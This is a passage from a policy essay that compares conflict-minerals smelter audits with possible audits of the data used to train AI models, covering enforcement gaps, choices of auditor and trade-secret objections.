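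The audits depend on upstream records, which smugglers falsify. GAO cites UN investigators who found smugglers using genuine traceability papers to pass off illegal ore. It also cites a 2022 report by the campaign group Global Witness, which accused the most widely used tagging scheme of labelling minerals from unapproved mines as coming from approved ones. allAfrica's *Who Buys Rwanda's Smuggled Coltan?* (June 2026) carried a new Global Witness report tracing over 2,000 tonnes of smuggled coltan, the ore of tantalum, into global markets despite such checks.

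An AI training run is like a smelter's furnace in that files from different suppliers are separate beforehand, but afterwards nobody can reliably sort the model's contents by source. Relatively few companies train large models, so auditing them is practical. Auditing the hosts of a few heavily used open datasets would be a useful second check. Smelter audits fail when the auditor simply accepts the suppliers' documents, and these audits would fail the same way.

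Disclosure alone has also had disappointing results. GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and found that violence had spread around small gold mines, perhaps because gold is easier to smuggle. The SEC disputed some of GAO's findings and methods. Experts told GAO that the rule had made companies better at tracing their minerals, so it may have improved records without changing much at the mines.

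Enforcement is weak too. In 2017, SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that omitted the detailed report, although most kept filing it, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) confirms that the relief was still in place this year. A repeal bill, *HR 7085* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), reached the House calendar in March. In June, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked the president to end the requirements, or at least revise or waive them.

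### Who could audit a developer

A regulator could demand a developer's logs without waiting for a lawsuit, and the EU's AI Office can already request documentation about training data. But a regulator could not rerun everything. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did so would spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Even checking a sample requires hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. They suggest that the developer could instead retrain a chosen interval and save checkpoints closer together, until the pieces are small enough for the auditor to check.

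Accredited private firms could do more audits, as they do for smelters, and could specialise in the technical work. But a firm that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning the auditors and rechecking some of their work. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public data trust that would license data to developers and verify that they used nothing else. The trust would know the terms on its own data, which an ordinary auditor would not, but it could not vouch for data from elsewhere.

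A court could also give an expert access in a particular case, as has happened without any special log. In 2024, OpenAI let experts for *The New York Times* search its training data on machines that OpenAI controlled. The newspaper's lawyers then told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of the experts' work, and OpenAI blamed the loss on a configuration change the plaintiffs had requested. An auditor should therefore keep its own copy of its results. Court experts can examine contracts and emails as well as training data, so they are best placed to find out whether a seller had the right to sell, but they get access only after someone has sued.

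### The trade secret objection

Developers object that an audit would expose their most valuable secrets, including the data mix, the training methods and the model itself. The concern is reasonable, because a stolen model can be copied and used immediately. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* acknowledges that commercial concerns may make developers reluctant to hand over training records.

An auditor does not need to take away copies of the data or model. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer disclose only hashes of them and supply the originals on a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no internet connection. Liu and Sharma's certificate is designed to keep the training method private. Regulators also routinely handle confidential bank records and drug formulas, and officials who leak them face penalties.

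The case for an audit is weaker when the auditor needs access to the full model, because even a careful auditor gives thieves another target. The case is much stronger for auditing supplier names and purchase contracts. An official can read these without running any part of the model, and they would reveal more about resold data than rerunning the training would.

A developer may also resist because a reliable log would be excellent evidence for anyone suing it. Few companies will create one unless a law, a large customer or an insurer requires it. Any requirement would mainly help with future models, because methods that log each training step cannot reconstruct a past run if the developer kept no such log.
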